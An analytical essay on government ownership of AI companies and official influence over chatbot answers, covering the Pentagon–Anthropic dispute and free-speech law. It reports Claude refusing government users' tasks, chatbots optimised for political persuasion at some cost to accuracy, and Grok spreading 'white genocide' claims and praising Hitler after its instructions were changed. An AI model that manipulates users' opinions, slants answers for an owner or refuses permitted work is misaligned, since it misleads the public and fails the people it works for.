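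Norway, which supporters of public stakes admire for its ownership, doesn't rely on shares alone, either. It collects most of its oil money by taxing profits from oil production at 78%, which raises far more than its dividends from Equinor. Bloomberg would recognise this approach, although he has never proposed such a rate. Oil companies accept it because they can't move the oil. An AI company can move its profits and some of its data centres, so Congress could not tax it nearly as heavily.

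### The defence industry

The defence industry, which Bloomberg uses as a warning, fits his argument poorly because private shareholders own nearly all of it. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics are ordinary listed companies.

The inefficiency he complains of is real but has other causes. For its largest weapons, the Pentagon is the main customer and has few sellers to choose from. It encouraged defence companies to merge after the Cold War, and by its own count the number of leading aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. Some contracts repay a company's costs and add a fee, which gives it little reason to economise. Contractors also spread work across many states, so that members of Congress will defend a programme to protect local jobs. In 2012 Congress paid for tank upgrades that the Army had asked to postpone, partly to keep a factory open in Lima,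 Ohio. (The government happens to own that factory, though General Dynamics runs it.)

Bloomberg's wording covers any close relationship between government and industry, not only ownership, so the example does serve as a warning in that broader sense. But it also suggests that an industry can develop most of the faults he lists through contracts and lobbying. AI companies already sell to the military and lobby the officials who approve their models, and they could continue to do both if the government owned no shares.

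Lutnick has drawn the opposite lesson from the same industry. Four days after the Intel deal, he said there was a "monstrous discussion" about taking stakes in defence companies, and he called Lockheed Martin "basically an arm of the US government" because it earns so much from federal contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Suggests Looking at Defense Sector After Intel Deal* (2025). On his reasoning, taxpayers who supply a company's revenue should share its profits, though they could also get that money by paying less for the weapons.

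In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $1 billion in the missile-engine business of L3Harris, a large defence contractor. If the Pentagon has to choose between those engines and a competitor's, it will own part of one bidder. How it awards those contracts will test Bloomberg's argument better than anything in the industry's past.

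## Government influence over what AI says

Bloomberg thinks a government stake in an AI company is more dangerous than one in a missile-engine business because an AI company's product is information. A stake in the engine business might lead the government to buy the wrong engines, but officials who can influence an AI company may also influence what millions of people read about taxes, wars and the officials themselves.

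He doesn't explain how that would work, but a company can shape its model's answers at several points. It chooses the text the model learns from, then rewards some kinds of answer over others in a later stage called post-training. It also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see. A new system prompt takes minutes to write and can reach every user the same day. The company can also filter questions and answers.

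Bloomberg mentions censorship, surveillance and propaganda. A censored model might refuse to discuss a minister's corruption trial. Surveillance would mean officials reading people's questions. Propaganda is harder to notice in a chatbot than in a newspaper, because each person gets a different answer in private. But researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, so they would probably catch a crude slant in a popular chatbot quickly, though a subtle one might last much longer.

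### Whether slanted answers change minds

Chatbots can change people's political opinions, at least in experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had talked to a persuasive model with a control group. The model most heavily optimised for persuasion moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

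Bloomberg expects the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. The experiments partly support this, since a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But how developers trained and instructed the model mattered more. Post-training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the best instructions increased it by up to 27%. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

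The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk about politics, and someone asking a chatbot for a recipe won't sit through an argument about immigration. The researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a government that wanted a propaganda chatbot could build one cheaply. A stake in OpenAI might give it a chatbot that people already use and trust, which is harder to build.

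States also influence AI output without owning the companies. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), by Hannah Waight and colleagues, compared 37 countries that have their own languages and found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this is only a correlation, the researchers then examined China. Text scripted or curated by the Chinese state made up about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in one large open training set, roughly 40 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers trained an open model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English.

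The study shows that what a state publishes can get into models built by foreign companies, probably without those companies intending it. It doesn't test what happens when a state owns shares. The closest evidence on ownership comes from older media. In *Who Owns the Media?* (2003), Simeon Djankov and colleagues recorded who controlled the largest newspapers and broadcasters in 97 countries, and found less press freedom where the state owned more of the press. But this may be because repressive governments are more inclined to own newspapers, and the 2003 study covered controlling owners, not owners of a 5% stake.

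### Who was ringing alarm bells

Bloomberg writes that "free speech activists" were sounding the alarm about government ownership, but doesn't name any. The clearest warning came from NetChoice, which says it defends free expression but is also a trade association for technology companies. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, opposed any forced partnership or financial stake. The group warned in its statement that "when the state controls the labs, it controls the outputs", which is close to a truism, but didn't explain how a small financial stake would amount to control.

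Adam Thierer was more careful in his statement for the R Street Institute, writing that ownership would give politicians "more leverage to directly or indirectly influence what AI models produce". At the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, were most concerned about a holding as large as the one Sanders proposed. They feared that the government could limit criticism or restrict access to information, and asked whether it could use a stake to get data about citizens that it couldn't otherwise obtain.

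Owning shares wouldn't by itself give the government access to users' conversations. A shareholder can ask to inspect certain company records but has no general right to users' data. A director can see much more, so this concern also applies mainly to a stake with board seats.

All three organisations generally favour free markets and would probably also have opposed government stakes in companies in other industries, such as a tractor maker. Groups that specialise in free speech were active on a related issue. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) filed a court brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, but it was about the Pentagon's treatment of the company, not government stakes.

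### When a company counts as the government

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. OpenAI can legally refuse to discuss a candidate, but a federal agency that silenced people because of their opinions would usually break the law. Whether public ownership would make an AI company part of the government is a question of state action, the legal term for conduct the Constitution restricts because the government is responsible for it.

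The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). In 1992 the artist Michael Lebron rented a billboard in New York's Penn Station for a political display, which the passenger railway Amtrak rejected. Amtrak's founding law said that it was not a government agency, but eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the government could not escape its constitutional duties "by simply resorting to the corporate form".

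Scalia relied on three facts, which the table applies to the two proposed stakes.

| Condition | Amtrak | 5% without votes | Half the shares, under the Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special law created the company | Yes | No | No, though the law would force some companies to split |
| It exists to pursue government aims | Yes | No | Partly, since only the public's directors would have such aims |
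| The government permanently appoints most directors | Yes | No | No, about half |

A passive 5% stake clearly fails the test. Scalia distinguished a government that "merely holds some shares" from one that controls a company through the people it appoints. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the second Bank of the United States, which the government partly owned. At Amtrak, the president directly appointed six of the nine directors, and the government's preferred shares let it choose two more.

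The Sanders bill is a closer case. *President Trump, don't follow Bernie Sander* (Decker, 2026) quotes the senator as promising "equal representation on each company's board", which is one director short of a majority. A company that underpaid the tax could end up more than half government-owned, and the government might then control its board. But Congress would not have founded the company. *Lebron* also distinguishes Amtrak from an existing private company that the government controls temporarily after acquiring its shares. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2017 when it held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was still private, although a federal agency had controlled it since 2008.

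However, the government's half share would have no end date, so a court might not regard its power as temporary. In a second Amtrak case in 2015, the Supreme Court gave more weight to the "practical reality" of federal control than to what Congress had called the company. On a strict reading of *Lebron*, OpenAI would probably remain private under the Sanders bill, but that would be uncertain until a court ruled.

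If OpenAI counted as part of the government, it could no longer ban users for their politics. But courts let the government promote its own views when it speaks for itself, so officials might argue that ChatGPT's answers were government speech and that they could slant them. OpenAI would probably also lose its right to resist, because the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, not one part of the government from another.

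### Persuasion and coercion

As long as a company is private, officials may criticise what it publishes but may not threaten it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. Maria Vullo was New York's chief financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. She urged banks and insurers to reconsider their links with gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

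All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes the principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that courts have to draw a fine line between persuading a company and coercing it. Courts consider factors including what the official said, whether the official had power over the company, and whether the company took the remark as a threat.

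That test is harder to apply if the government is an owner. If the commerce secretary told OpenAI to make ChatGPT friendlier to the president's tariffs or lose approval for its next model, that would be a threat, and OpenAI could sue. But suppose a government-appointed director suggested the same change at a board meeting and the other directors agreed. Directors routinely make suggestions, so there would be no threat for a court to find, and the company would have no reason to sue over its own board's decision.

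Users would find it hard to sue instead. Decker recalls conservatives' anger at platforms for removing posts during the Covid pandemic, often, he says, at the government's urging. Some of the people affected sued, but in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed their case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because they could not show that pressure from officials had caused the platforms to remove their posts. Someone given a slanted answer about tariffs would have at least as much trouble tracing it to a board meeting.

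It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Judges have begun to consider this in lawsuits against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. FIRE warns that if AI speech isn't protected, officials could "mandate" what models produce instead of applying pressure. Public ownership would then make little difference to their power.

### Influence without shares

The government already has several ways to influence AI output. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and politically neutral. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for the removal of its model.

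The order's examples of bias all come from the left, though few people would object to its general aim of truthful and neutral models. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the "ideological dogmas" that a model must not favour. The order limits officials' power, since a company can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. It also applies only to what the government buys, and says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Still, training separate models for officials and for everyone else is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts has some reason to change the model that the public uses.

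The Federal Trade Commission later considered going further by applying the law against deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. It invited comments on a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy in AI systems". The Future of Free Speech (2026), a think tank, objected that the policy would make the government "the arbiter of truth" and let the commission punish companies for undefined "ideological objectives". The commission could use such a policy against any AI company that sells to consumers, whether or not the public owned part of it.

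China uses both regulation and ownership. Since August 2023 its rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and private companies such as DeepSeek have to comply. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. This is a better example for Bloomberg than anything in his column, because it shows how much influence can come with a stake much smaller than 5%. However, the influence came from the board seat and the state's power to close the company.

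### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious American confrontation over an AI model's behaviour also occurred without government ownership. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats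 are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. About an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a social media post and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the administration, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after blacklisting it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

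A month later, the D.C. Circuit let the other designation stand by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also accepted that Claude was a risk because the limits Anthropic had trained into it had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin took a milder view of one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

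Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

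Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose a supplier whose model does what it wants, but they disagree about whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views. The dispute was mainly about weapons and surveillance, not what Claude tells the public, and it would be hard to describe a model's unwelcome opinions about tariffs as sabotage. But a company that watched the case would have learned that it can lose far more than one contract by refusing a demand about how its model behaves.

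### What a stake would add

Huddleston and DeHaven ask how the dispute would have gone if the government had been a large shareholder as well as a customer. If the government had held 5% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, the dispute would probably have gone much the same way. The stake might have restrained the Pentagon a little, because at Anthropic's July valuation of $965 billion, a blacklisting that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost the public $4.8 billion.

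Hegseth might not have needed an ultimatum if the government had held half of Anthropic's votes and board seats. If the president controlled the public's directors, they could have demanded that Anthropic drop its two restrictions and blocked other business until it did. Anthropic might then have given in without a lawsuit, and the public would have learned much less about what had happened. Lin's account draws on emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official and on an Anthropic executive's description of the February meeting. Both became public because the company fought back.

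The law against coercion depends heavily on a company being willing to resist, and a government that holds enough votes in the company can stop it from resisting. This is the best argument for Bloomberg's position on speech, although he doesn't make it. It is strong against the Sanders bill but weak against the OpenAI offer, unless the 5% stake came with a board seat or a golden share whose veto covered changes to the model.

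### Private owners can slant AI too

Bloomberg doesn't mention that private owners already have the power he fears. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. That July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company apologised. Users also found that a new version searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians.

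Sanders could reasonably ask why one billionaire should have this power and elected officials should not. Public directors might stop an owner from using a chatbot to promote his own views, and voters can remove a president but not Musk. However, anyone who disliked Grok could switch to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini within a minute. People noticed Grok's failures quickly, partly because its competitors gave such different answers.

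A government with shares in every leading company could weaken that protection. Equal stakes would remove the regulator's financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but they would also give one owner influence over all the main chatbots. This arrangement would be the fairest to competitors, but also the most dangerous for speech if each stake carried real power. It would be much less of a problem if the shares had no votes.

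Different rules would therefore help with different dangers.

| Danger | Rule that would limit it | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officials slant answers through the board | Non-voting shares, with no directors or veto | Threats from regulators and customers |
| Officials make requests in private | Publish every government request about a model's output | Hints and phone calls |
| Officials read users' conversations | No user data for the public's fund or its directors | Searches under a warrant |
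| One owner influences every chatbot | A low limit on the fund's share of votes in any company | Rules that apply to the whole industry |
| A private owner slants answers | Publish system prompts and keep the market open to competitors | Slant introduced in training |

Congress already bars federal agencies from spending the money it gives them on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" inside the United States. That ban would not cover an AI company funded by its own sales, even if the public owned half of it, so Congress would need to write a new one.

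A ban on interference may not stop a determined president. Voice of America, the federal government's international broadcaster, has a legal "firewall" that forbids officials to interfere in its journalism. In March 2025 Trump ordered its parent agency to cut its work to the minimum required by law. Managers put nearly all the journalists on leave, and many broadcasts stopped. The firewall protected what the reporters said but didn't protect the broadcaster itself from cuts. The government would have much less power over OpenAI than it had over Voice of America, which it wholly owned and funded.
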